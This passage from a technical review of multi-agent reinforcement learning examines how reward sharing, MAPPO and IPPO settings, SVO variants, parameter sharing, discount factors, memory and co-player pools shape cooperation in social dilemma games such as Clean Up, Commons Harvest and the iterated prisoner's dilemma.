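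Collective return does not measure this inequality. Under common reward, only the total matters in training, so an agent that cleans all day and never eats an apple may be doing what it was trained to do. If the agents represent people or firms with separate interests, the same outcome is a poor solution. Mohamed and colleagues found that their most productive configurations often left one agent with almost no reward. They therefore also report the lowest agent's return and the Nash welfare, which is the product of the agents' returns and is close to zero if any agent's return is.

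### The self-interest level of a game

Agents need not pool all their rewards to cooperate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines the self-interest level, s*, as the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while reward exchange still resolves the dilemma. For n players it lies between 1/n and 1, and for the prisoner's dilemma above it is 2/3. A high level means that players need to care only a little about one another. Adding a constant to all payoffs, multiplying them by a positive number, or repeating the game a fixed number of times does not change s*.

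Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level of three Melting Pot games using independent PPO agents with separate networks. They first trained a single agent on its own reward, then added players one at a time until the group was complete. The resulting selfish policies were meant to be a difficult starting point. They then lowered s in steps, training for 18 million environment steps at each value, with five random seeds. The self-interest level is the largest s at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best one measured.

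During pretraining in the seven-player game Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing in all five seeds, but groups of five to seven emptied the patches. As the group grows, each player bears a smaller share of the damage it does, and at five players that share was apparently too small to restrain them. The score of IPPO with individual reward therefore depends on group size, and the baseline can fail in a seven-player game even if it does well in versions with fewer players.

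| | s = 0.33 | s = 0.29 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange ratio k | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Commons Harvest, collective return | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Clean Up, collective return | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues place the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The Commons Harvest estimate is based on a sharp jump in return. The Clean Up estimate is less secure, because the test at 0.29 gave a p-value of 0.06 and the researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as a worse result. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same estimate as Commons Harvest.

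The level is in theory a property of the game, but these estimates also depend on the learner. Willis and colleagues repeated the training with agents that had learned the game without other players. These agents also reached cooperation at values of s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The published levels therefore describe how much sharing is enough to move PPO out of a selfish equilibrium, which takes more sharing than avoiding one. In SocialJax's Harvest: Open, a ratio of 0.5 gave only 283, against 420 for common reward, although the estimate for Commons Harvest would make 0.4 sufficient. The two studies used different layouts, episode lengths and training schedules, so the levels should not be carried over from one implementation to another.

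In the repeated experiments, training at the self-interest level gave better results than a team reward in both games, which fits SocialJax's finding for Clean Up. Team reward also left a lot of room for improvement. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone on the map collected more apples than the combined total of seven agents trained on what was effectively a team reward. Those seven had no selfish reason to get in each other's way, so the loss came entirely from poor coordination.

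The third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma under the paper's definition, because total welfare was highest when one player defected. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the collective return. Green mushrooms were the best choice even for a selfish agent, since eating them makes more of them grow for co-players to eat later. But PPO agents trained directly with five players ate almost only red ones, which Willis and colleagues attribute to the long delay before the reward arrives. Agents that started alone, with other players added gradually, did learn to eat the green ones.

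SocialJax's Mushrooms has somewhat different rules, and its selfish agents trained without such a curriculum, so their score of 232 may partly reflect the same difficulty. Attributing the whole gap between 232 and 415 to selfishness would assume that PPO found the best selfish policy, which it did not do in the older version of the game.

### SocialJax's MAPPO baseline

Guo and colleagues attribute MAPPO's strong performance in Clean Up and Mushrooms to its access to information from all agents, and write that the centralised value function helps to incentivise prosocial behaviour. This explanation needs other evidence because, as the previous section showed, an accurate centralised critic leaves each agent's expected gradient unchanged. The paper's published hyperparameters for Clean Up suggest a simpler explanation.

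| Setting | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Individual | Common |
| Parallel environments | 256 | 4 |
| Steps per environment in each update | 1,000 | 100 |
| Environment steps in each update | 256,000 | 400 |
| Minibatches per pass over the data | 500 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 | 0.2, with a scaling option on |

By default, MAPPO trains agents on a common reward and IPPO trains each agent on its individual reward. Comparing them with these defaults would mostly measure the effect of the reward. In Clean Up, switching IPPO from individual to common reward raised its return from 0 to 970 without any change to the critic.

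IPPO uses 640 times as much data per update as MAPPO. Both algorithms train for 300 million environment steps, so IPPO updates its policy about 1,170 times and MAPPO 750,000 times. Both make two passes over each batch. Counting minibatches, MAPPO takes about five times as many gradient steps, each on about a fifth as much data and with twice the learning rate.

MAPPO's short batches also cover less of the game. Clean Up episodes last 1,000 steps, so an IPPO batch contains whole episodes, while a MAPPO batch contains a tenth of an episode from each of four copies of the game. If those copies start together, as they would by default with episodes of fixed length, every MAPPO batch comes from a single phase of the game. The river is clean during the first 50 steps, for example, so the first batch of each episode would include much less pollution than the later ones.

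The scaling option may matter too. If it divides the clipping range by the number of agents, as Sun and colleagues' bound would recommend, MAPPO's range in Clean Up is about 0.03. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO trains more stably with small clipping ranges than with large ones. They also found that normalising the critic's targets often helps and never hurts, because reward scales vary so much between environments. A common reward that sums seven payoffs has a different scale from an individual one, but neither list of settings for Clean Up includes this normalisation.

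A comparison with these settings would therefore confound the critic with at least the reward, the batch size, the number and size of gradient steps, and possibly the clipping range. Common reward helps MAPPO in Clean Up, but 400-step batches probably make its learning noisier. Guo and colleagues report that MAPPO did much worse than IPPO with common reward in Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement, and attribute MAPPO's unstable training to a critic that has to process every agent's observations. Small batches could produce the same instability if those games used similar settings.

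The published lists may not give the exact settings behind the training curves. Both include a note that the reward scheme can be switched, and Guo and colleagues refer readers to their code repository for further details. Anyone using the curves as evidence about centralised critics should first check the configuration of the repository's MAPPO script for each game. Rerunning MAPPO with individual reward and 256 environments of 1,000 steps would be better still.

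### Why a method's "selfish" setting is not the baseline

Many methods for mixed-incentive games have a parameter that runs from selfish to altruistic, and it is tempting to use the selfish end as the baseline. In SVO, that parameter is an angle. McKee and colleagues define the reward angle as

θ(R) = arctan(average reward of the co-players / agent's own reward),

so it is 0° if only the agent earns something, 45° if everyone earns the same and 90° if only the co-players do. Each agent has a preferred angle θ* and trains on

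Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θ(R)|,

where the weight w sets the strength of the preference. An agent with θ* = 0° is called individualistic, but its objective is not its own payoff. Whenever its co-players earn something, the reward angle moves away from 0° and the agent pays a penalty.

In Coins this gives the individualistic SVO agent a competitive motive, because it has a stronger reason to exploit its co-player than an agent with individual reward does. Without any smoothing of rewards over time, if the agent takes a coin of the co-player's colour, the rewards are 1 and −2, the angle is −1.11 radians and the agent's utility is 1 − 1.11w. If the co-player takes the coin, the rewards are 0 and 1, the angle is 1.57 radians and the agent's utility is −1.57w. Taking the coin is therefore worth 1 + 0.46w more to the SVO agent than letting the co-player take it, compared with 1 more for an agent with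 individual reward.

Guo and colleagues' results show what this does to the scores:

| Game | SVO at 0° | IPPO, individual reward | SVO at 90° | IPPO, common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 67 | 255 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 1,411 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 446 | 648 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 232 | 401 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 228 | 505 |
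| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 23 | 144 | 53 | 227 |

In Mushrooms, the return at the altruistic SVO angle of 90° is 67 times the return at 0°, but only 1.7 times that of IPPO with individual reward. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, a plot of SVO alone would show the return rising from 23 to 53 but omit the 144 that selfish PPO earned. SVO at 0° scored slightly above the baseline only in the Harvest games.

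The way researchers tune the weight w adds to the problem. McKee et al. and Guo et al. both chose w by testing populations of altruistic agents at 90° and kept that value for every other angle. They therefore chose w to make altruists productive, not to make 0° agents behave like ordinary selfish learners. Plain PPO corresponds to w = 0 at any angle.

The altruistic end also differs from common reward. An agent at 90° still receives its own payoff in full, and the angle depends only on the proportions of the rewards, so it is the same on a step where everyone earns 1 as on a step where everyone earns 10. This may explain why the two columns on the altruistic side of the table differ so much, with SVO ahead in Clean Up and far behind in Harvest: Open.

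A later version avoids the first problem. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), agents train on

Uᵢ = rᵢ cos θ + (average reward of the co-players) × sin θ,

which at 0° is exactly the agent's own reward. Between 0° and 90° this is reward exchange in another notation, up to a constant factor, with k = tan θ / (n−1). In a two-player game, 45° is common reward. In a seven-player game, an agent at 45° counts each co-player's reward only a sixth as much as its own, and common reward corresponds to about 80.5°.

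Mohamed and colleagues use a third version, which adds the SVO term to the agent's ordinary objective. When they apply the term to the policy update, an angle of 0° multiplies the agent's own advantages by a constant. Their normalisation removes this constant, so the update is the same as in plain PPO. When they apply the term to the reward, the same angle adds a running sum of the agent's past payoffs. The objective is still entirely selfish, but the added sum can change what the critic learns and how quickly. "SVO at 0°" therefore means a penalty on co-players' gains in one paper and the plain individual reward in another, while in the third its meaning depends on whether the term is applied to the policy update or the reward.

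## Shared networks and training settings

Besides the reward, researchers must choose whether the agents share one network and which numerical training settings to use. Most of these choices affect only how quickly and reliably agents learn rewarded behaviour. A few, such as the discount factor and the policy's memory, change which behaviour earns the highest return.

### Pooling experience

Under parameter sharing, all agents use one set of policy weights and usually one set of critic weights. Each agent still acts on its own observation, but every agent's samples go into the same batch. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO objective averages PPO's clipped term over all agents and time steps. With seven agents, each update uses seven times as many samples as one agent collects. According to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), this larger batch can make training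 faster and more stable.

Agents that share a policy network also get the same action probabilities when they have the same observation. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) show the drawback with a small team game in which both agents receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 0** | 0 | 2 |
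| **Agent 1: action 1** | 2 | −1 |

Two agents with different roles can earn 2 every time. If both must choose action 0 with the same probability x, their expected payoff is −5x² + 6x − 1, which peaks at 0.8 when x = 0.6.

The usual remedy is an identity input, a vector of zeros with a single 1 marking the agent's index, which lets one network represent different behaviour for different agents. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds it so that agents that share a network can take on different roles.

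How much an agent-identity input helps depends on the game. Lee and colleagues found no noticeable gain for independent learners in two cooperative tasks. In the video game Pong, however, nearly every algorithm that shared a network failed to learn without the input, because the network could not determine which paddle it controlled. The exception was a recurrent version of MAPPO, which could infer this from earlier observations. Coins has the same ambiguity, so a shared network needs either an identity input or observations that mark the agent's own colour in a standard way.

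### Why copies still defect

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma use the same network, it is tempting to expect cooperation, since any change one of them makes happens to the other too. Let both cooperate with probability p. Substituting p₁ = p₂ = p into the payoff formula gives each player

u = 1 − 2p + 4p = 1 + 2p,

which rises with p. A learner that followed the slope of this function would end in full cooperation.

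PPO with individual rewards does not follow that slope. It multiplies the direction that makes each agent's action more probable by that agent's own advantage, then averages the two products. Each product has an expected value of −2, the effect of an agent's cooperation on its own payoff. The slope of 1 + 2p also includes +4, the effect of the co-player's cooperation. Estimating this term would require multiplying the direction for agent 2's action by agent 1's advantage, and the pooled objective contains no such product. The estimator treats the co-player as part of the environment, even though the two agents share every weight.

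Sharing a network gives PPO twice as much data for the same estimate, so the agents learn to defect with less noise. Training each agent on the total payoff adds the missing +4 and gives a gradient of +2, which is the slope of 1 + 2p.

The argument depends on the two agents sampling their actions independently. If a bug gave both agents the same random numbers, two copies of the network with the same observation would always choose the same action. Each agent would then earn 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so PPO would learn to cooperate. Surprising results from agents that share a network are a reason to check the random seeds.

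Matched actions may also explain some results for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and mostly picks the highest. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) finds that a Q-learner playing against itself can learn to cooperate in the repeated game at γ = 0.6, and that a deep Q-network behaves similarly. The share of runs that reach cooperation depends on the step size and the exploration rate. Two greedy copies that observe the same situation choose the same action, so most of their experience consists of matched moves, where cooperation gives a higher reward than defection. PPO samples its actions from its policy, which does not produce this correlation between copies, so evidence from Q-learners does not transfer to it.

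Cooperation among Q-learners that share a network is also fragile. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All agents used one deep Q-network and observed only the previous round's moves. Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, and the collapse was worst where the payoffs favoured defection most strongly. Splitting the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently made the collapse less severe.

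Weng and Lee conclude that cooperation collapses because the shared network's internal representation no longer separates cooperative from defecting situations. Incentives could also explain part of the collapse. With more exploration, each neighbour's next move depends less on what the agent just did, and this weaker reciprocity makes defection the better reply. The grouping result is stronger evidence for their view because the payoffs and exploration schedule stayed the same.

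### What sharing does to scores

The clearest evidence for sharing comes from team games. Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO on ten StarCraft maps with a shared network and with separate ones, using six seeds. The shared version had the higher median win rate on all ten. Five of the maps show the range:

| Map | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| *2s3z* | 100% | 99% |
| *corridor* | 100% | 82% |
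| *5m_vs_6m* | 89% | 44% |
| *6h_vs_8z* | 88% | 11% |
| *MMM2* | 91% | 13% |

In SocialJax, by contrast, sharing networks made almost no difference to IPPO's learning curves under either individual or common reward, and training times were nearly the same.

The amount of data probably accounts for much of this difference. The StarCraft runs collected 3,200 environment steps per update, so a separate network had only 3,200 samples. The published IPPO settings for Clean Up collect 256,000 steps per update, 80 times as many. Pooling seven agents' samples adds little when each agent already has plenty. If this explanation is right, sharing could still have a large effect in social dilemma experiments with small batches, and the SocialJax result should not be carried over to them.

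Agents can also earn similar returns while behaving differently. Guo and colleagues see one advantage in separate networks, because agents with their own policies need not all converge on the same convention. A curve of average return would not show this difference.

Lee and colleagues think the IPPO predators described earlier never learned to hunt together in Simple Tag because they did not share networks. But their MAPPO predators also had separate networks and learned to trap the prey. Separate networks may have made the task harder for IPPO, but they did not make cooperation impossible.

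There are several compromises between full sharing and fully separate networks. Selective sharing gives one network to each group of similar agents, as *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) describes, with groups based on robot type, available actions or inferred role. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much agents differ and regroups them during training. *Prism* (2026) compares several such schemes and describes fully separate networks as a strong baseline that needs many parameters. This research is mostly about how agents with different abilities can specialise. In a typical social dilemma, the agents have the same abilities, and the difficulty is that each is trained on its own payoff.

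### HAPPO and separate networks

HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent PPO) is the best-known challenge to MAPPO's reliance on shared networks. It gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one after another instead of all at once.

The team game above shows why the order matters. Suppose both agents choose action 0 with probability 0.7. Against that policy, action 0 earns an agent 0.6 on average and action 1 earns 1.1. If both switch to action 1 at once, the team's payoff is −1, the worst in the table. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 then responds to agent 1's new policy, agent 2 chooses action 0 and the team earns 2.

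HAPPO does this without collecting new data. As the code in *FP3O* (2023) shows, HAPPO multiplies each agent's advantages by the product of the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated. This reweights the old samples as if those agents had used their new policies.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the idealised procedure behind HAPPO never lowers the team's return and converges to a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes a common reward and policies that see the full state. The equilibrium can be a poor one, since joint foraging is still an equilibrium in a stag hunt with common reward. *B2MAPO* (2024) adds that the proof's bound does not guarantee an improvement after each agent's update within the sequence, even if every policy changes only slightly.

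Zhong and colleagues report that, on six cooperative benchmarks, HAPPO and related methods generally beat their simultaneous-update counterparts when agents differ, and that the margin grows with the differences. On StarCraft tasks, where agents are mostly alike, HAPPO matched or beat the alternatives without sharing a network between agents. HAPPO differs from a shared-network MAPPO baseline in both its networks and its update order, so measuring the effect of update order alone requires a MAPPO run with separate networks.

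Despite these results, HAPPO can still fail in social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma with individual rewards and ε = 0.2, agent 1 lowers its cooperation probability from 0.5 to 0.4. Agent 2 then responds to the new policy, but its gradient is still −2, so it makes the same update. Both earn 1.8, as they do with IPPO.

### Settings that matter in team games

Yu and colleagues also varied MAPPO's training settings one at a time on cooperative tasks. They present most of the results as curves and bar charts, so the table describes the effects without giving a win rate for each.

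| Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value normalisation | Critic's targets rescaled with a running mean and standard deviation, or left alone | Essential in Spread, a navigation task with returns from below −200 to 0; better or steadier on several StarCraft maps |
| Passes over each batch | 5, 10 or 15 | 15 led to consistently worse StarCraft policies, especially on *MMM2* and *corridor* |
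| Minibatches per pass | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 was best on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps; with 4, MAPPO solved none of the maps selected for the test |
| Clipping range | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.05 was slower on several maps but reliably good; 0.2 and above often gave worse policies |
| Batch size | Multiples of the size in the main experiments | Poor results below a critical size; above it, often no gain and wasted experience |
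| Dead agents | Four ways of handling a unit after it dies | Masking the critic's input was the best overall |

When a StarCraft unit dies, its own features become zero but the rest of the global state does not, so the critic must make predictions from an unusual mixture that appears in only about 20% of the data. Death masking replaces the critic's whole input for that unit with zeros plus the agent's identity, so the critic needs to learn only one average value per dead agent. This lowered the critic's error on the vast majority of maps. Leaving out the identity hurt performance on *3s5z_vs_3s6z*, where units may take on different roles.

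These recommendations date from 2021 and apply to teams with a common reward. Yu and colleagues suspect that few passes over each batch and tight clipping help because they limit how much agents change between updates. The same reasoning should apply to games with separate interests, although in the prisoner's dilemma smaller updates only slow the move to defection.

Few studies test these settings in social dilemmas. SocialJax's published IPPO settings for Clean Up follow the advice to make few passes over each batch, using only two, but they split each batch into 500 minibatches. IPPO therefore takes 1,000 gradient steps per update, compared with 5 to 15 for most of the StarCraft runs. It still learned to cooperate under common reward, so using many minibatches does not always prevent learning, but SocialJax reports no comparison with fewer.

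Value normalisation also seems worth testing, because returns in Clean Up can rise from 0 to well over 1,000 as agents learn, and the critic's targets change with them. Masking may matter in games where a zapped player leaves the map or freezes for a while, but it would need adapting because these players return and, with individual rewards, earn nothing while away. No published ablation seems to settle either question for PPO in a social dilemma.

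### Discount factor and episode length

The discount threshold for reciprocity is 0.5 against a co-player that never forgives a defection. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) concludes that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured this threshold and learned little about the algorithm.

Most current work uses γ = 0.99, far above the threshold, where the starting policies matter more. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) studies a two-state prisoner's dilemma in which players do best by taking turns cooperating. Three types of learner, including an actor-critic method related to PPO, found this solution from one set of starting policies once γ exceeded a critical value. None came near it at any discount factor when they started from uniformly random policies,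 which resemble those of new PPO agents.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, also found that patience is not enough for cooperation. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to train policies that remembered the previous round. Cooperation emerged reliably only when it was the better action in every round, so that the game was no longer a dilemma. Patience did help Q-learners in a study described in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), where raising the discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated.

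Agents that give more weight to future rewards can also learn to defect more. Leibo and colleagues varied the discount factor of deep Q-learners in Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Firing the beam takes time, but the player can collect more apples once the rival is gone. Agents with higher discount factors defected more, except when apples were so plentiful that removing the rival brought no benefit.

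In Commons Harvest, the discount factor and the episode length together determine how much a player loses by overharvesting. Suppose a player takes one extra apple now, which permanently ends regrowth in a cell that would otherwise produce an apple with probability 0.025 per step. If someone picks each apple as it appears, the cell's future apples are worth 0.025 × (γ + γ² + … ) up to the end of the episode.

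| Discount factor | Steps left | Value of the cell's later apples | One player's share, if seven split them equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 15.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 4.5 | 0.65 |

A player alone on the map should spare the cell in all three cases, because the cell's future apples are worth more than one apple now. With seven players, a selfish agent should spare it only in the second case, and either a lower discount factor or a shorter episode is enough to make destroying it the better choice. This calculation leaves out much of the game, including the chance that someone else destroys the cell anyway, but it shows that two ordinary settings can determine whether there is a dilemma. No one appears to have measured either effect for PPO in these grid games.

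In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, showing agents the time step can remove the cooperative equilibrium, even at a high discount factor. If the players know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both should defect. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start.

### Entropy bonus and reward scale

The effect of the entropy bonus depends on its size relative to the rewards. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns 2 more than cooperating, the best policy under a bonus of coefficient β cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(2/β)). At β = 0.01, the value in SocialJax's published settings, this is practically zero. Dividing all payoffs by 100 without changing β raises it to about 12%, so the "selfish" baseline sometimes cooperates even though the game is strategically identical. Normalising the advantages removes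 this dependence on overall scale from the policy update, so it is worth checking whether an implementation does this.

In Yang and colleagues' public goods game, a larger entropy bonus produced some cooperation at values where selfish agents should defect, but in Weng and Lee's grid, more exploration destroyed cooperation. These results are compatible because randomness adds cooperative acts to a population that would otherwise always defect, but disrupts a population whose cooperation depends on neighbours responding to one another. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) also has to correct for the exploration rate to predict where pairs of Q-learners with a one-round memory start to cooperate.

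Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, but clipping rewards to a fixed range can change them. Lee and colleagues clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 in their Atari games, as is common for that benchmark. In Coins, a player loses 2 when the other player takes its coin, and this clipping would reduce the loss to 1. The collector gains 1, so taking the coin would no longer lower the group's total reward. In Coop Mining, clipping would make gold worth no more than iron, and in the prisoner's dilemma it would give mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same reward. Clipping rewards for only one algorithm in a comparison would therefore train the two algorithms on different games.

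### Memory

A policy can reciprocate only if it has some record of the co-player's past actions. Garrido-Merchán therefore concludes that reported cooperation rates depend jointly on the algorithm, the discount factor and the memory, and that comparing a recurrent policy with a memoryless one compares two classes of policy instead of two learning rules.

Researchers give agents memory by adding a recurrent layer, which carries information from step to step, or by stacking several recent observations into one input. Yu and colleagues used recurrent networks on most StarCraft maps and four stacked observations on two others. The effect of memory varies across cooperative tasks. Lee and colleagues found that in a communication task, recurrence greatly improved an independent Q-learner, which caught up with the multi-agent algorithms, but made no difference to MAPPO. In Space Invaders, both algorithms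 did better without recurrence.

Memory makes cooperation possible for selfish learners but not likely, because it does not improve the search for cooperative strategies. Lerer and Peysakhovich's policies could represent tit-for-tat and other strategies that sustain cooperation, but learning did not find them.

In grid games, agents without memory can still see some effects of past actions. A bare patch in Commons Harvest shows that someone overharvested, but not who did it, and a player that has moved out of view leaves no other trace. SocialJax's published settings for Clean Up list a convolutional network, which processes the current view, and no recurrent layer. The zero return of IPPO with individual rewards in that game is therefore a result for agents with little or no memory of what particular co-players did. SocialJax does not test whether recurrent agents would do better there under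 the same rewards. A new method that adds a recurrent policy needs a recurrent IPPO baseline to separate the effect of memory from the effect of the rest of the method.

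## Who the agents train with and are tested with

Memory lets an agent reciprocate, but whether reciprocity benefits it depends on the other players. An IPPO agent treats its co-players as part of the environment, so changing them can alter its learning problem as much as changing the rules. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, for example, cooperation depended on a large population with varied learning rates. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest, a fifth selfish agent was enough to ruin the apple patches.

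"IPPO with individual rewards" is an incomplete description of a baseline because it doesn't specify whether the co-players are copies of the agent, separate learners or fixed policies, how many kinds of co-player the agent meets, or whether it can tell them apart. Agents in a social dilemma usually train only with one another, and two selfish learners trained this way tend to defect.

### Cooperation from a varied pool

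Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate using a plain learning rule by changing who they trained with. The agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. These are the payoffs from the earlier examples after subtracting 1 and halving, so the incentives are the same.

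Each agent is a recurrent network that takes in the whole game so far. It plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that remembers only the previous round. Each fixed strategy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. Agents are not told what kind of player they face, so they have to work it out from its moves.

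Weis and colleagues tested two learners. One is independent A2C (advantage actor-critic), in which each agent follows the policy gradient of its own reward using advantages from its own critic. It resembles IPPO without the clipping and the repeated passes over each batch. The other is Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a sequence model to predict actions, observations and rewards, and favours actions that do well in the model's simulations of the next 15 rounds. Averaged over ten random seeds, both learners converged to cooperation. Both ended in defection in each of two ablations.

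| Training condition | Co-players | Can the agent tell who it is playing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | Half learners, half random fixed strategies | Only from the moves | Cooperation |
| Mixed pool with labels | The same | Yes, from the start of the game | Mutual defection |
| No mixed pool | One other learner | There is only one kind | Mutual defection |

In the second condition, the label an agent received against a fixed strategy was that strategy's actual probabilities, and the label it received against a learner was a row of zeros.

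Over a long game, steady cooperation earns more than steady defection against only about 7% of randomly drawn strategies. This requires x − y to be above 0.5, where x is the share of rounds in which a fixed strategy cooperates with a player that always cooperates, and y is the share in which it cooperates with one that always defects. An agent that played only against these strategies and could not adapt would do best to defect, but an agent that can adapt gains by finding out early which strategy it faces.

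With the labels, an agent does not have to infer whether it is facing a learner or a fixed strategy. It can use a separate policy against learners, and the learners then train together much as if the fixed strategies did not exist. This would explain why both ablations had the same outcome.

### From adaptation to extortion

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by a chain of three effects, and they tested each link with PPI agents in a separate experiment.

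1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to identify its opponent and move towards the best reply within a single game. This is in-context learning: the network's weights stay fixed during the game, but its behaviour changes because its input includes the moves so far.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unequal terms.
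3. **Mutual shaping.** They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within a game, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and the weight updates then made both more cooperative from one game to the next.

William Press and Freeman Dyson defined extortion precisely for this game in a 2012 paper. A player could use the following strategy, with the original payoffs (3, −1, 5 and 1).

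| Previous round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Extorter cooperated, co-player defected | 0.3 |
| Extorter defected, co-player cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the co-player always defects, the extorter soon defects for good and both earn 1 per round. If the co-player always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in five rounds out of seven. The co-player then earns about 1.86 per round, more than the 1 it earns by defecting, and the extorter earns about 3.57, more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. The extorter takes three quarters of the gains above mutual defection. A co-player that adapts towards higher reward therefore ends up cooperating, and the extorter profits from this adaptation.

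Two rigid copies of this strategy would do badly against each other, because sooner or later both would defect in the same round and neither would ever cooperate again. The third link in the chain therefore requires agents that apply pressure and still respond to it. Training in the mixed pool produces both behaviors, because the random strategies keep adaptation useful and the other learners adapt enough to be worth extorting. Earlier opponent-shaping algorithms produced similar pressure by building the co-player's learning into the update rule or by having some agents learn more slowly than others.

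The evidence for this chain is weaker for A2C, the learner closer to IPPO, than for PPI. Weis and colleagues repeated the steps with A2C, using five seeds, and the adaptation result held. In the second step, the A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen opponent, compared with about 0.9 for PPI, but its irregular play suggested a complicated exploit specific to that opponent rather than regular extortion. In the third step, the A2C pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to defection, which they attribute to unstable training. A2C did cooperate in the full mixed pool, so its cooperation there is better established than the explanation for it.

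A simpler account also fits the two ablations. An agent that cannot yet tell whether its co-player is a learner or a fixed reciprocating strategy has a reason to try cooperating early in the game. If learners often do this with one another, each meets co-players that respond to cooperation, and reciprocity can spread without extortion. Weis and colleagues report that, early in mixed-pool training, both kinds of learner begin a game by trying to extort their co-player and cooperate more later in the game. That supports their account, but the ablations alone cannot show which account is correct.

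The result may not carry over to IPPO. No replication, PPO version or published objection seems to have appeared by December 2026. PPO might behave similarly, because every probability ratio is 1 at the start of each update, so with the same advantages its first gradient step is in the same direction as A2C's. Clipping limits the later steps, which reuse the same data. This might reduce the instability that made some A2C pairs collapse, or it might change the outcome in another way. The game is also small, with two actions, a fixed length and a complete record of past moves. Clean Up agents without a recurrent layer could not adapt in this way.

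### PPO self-play in traffic

A single network can also provide varied agents to train with. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used PPO to train simulated drivers, each with its own destination and reward. One shared network with six million parameters controls all road users, including cyclists and pedestrians, so the method is close to IPPO with parameter sharing. The simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

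The simulator randomises the agents' bodies and rewards. Each agent's reward has its own weights on reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. An agent observes its own weights but not those of other agents. Some drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. As in the mixed pool of Weis and colleagues, an agent has to act without knowing its co-players' types.

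The trained policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without having seen any human driving. The scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax come from recorded human driving, but a rule-based model controls the other vehicles, though the paper describes the result as success among human drivers. These vehicles follow the recorded human paths in Waymax and the centre of the lane in nuPlan. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

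The paper reports 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For comparison, it cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. The two figures do not measure the same skill, because the 17.5 years come from self-play in which every vehicle runs the same policy with its reward weights set for safety, while human drivers share the road with strangers.

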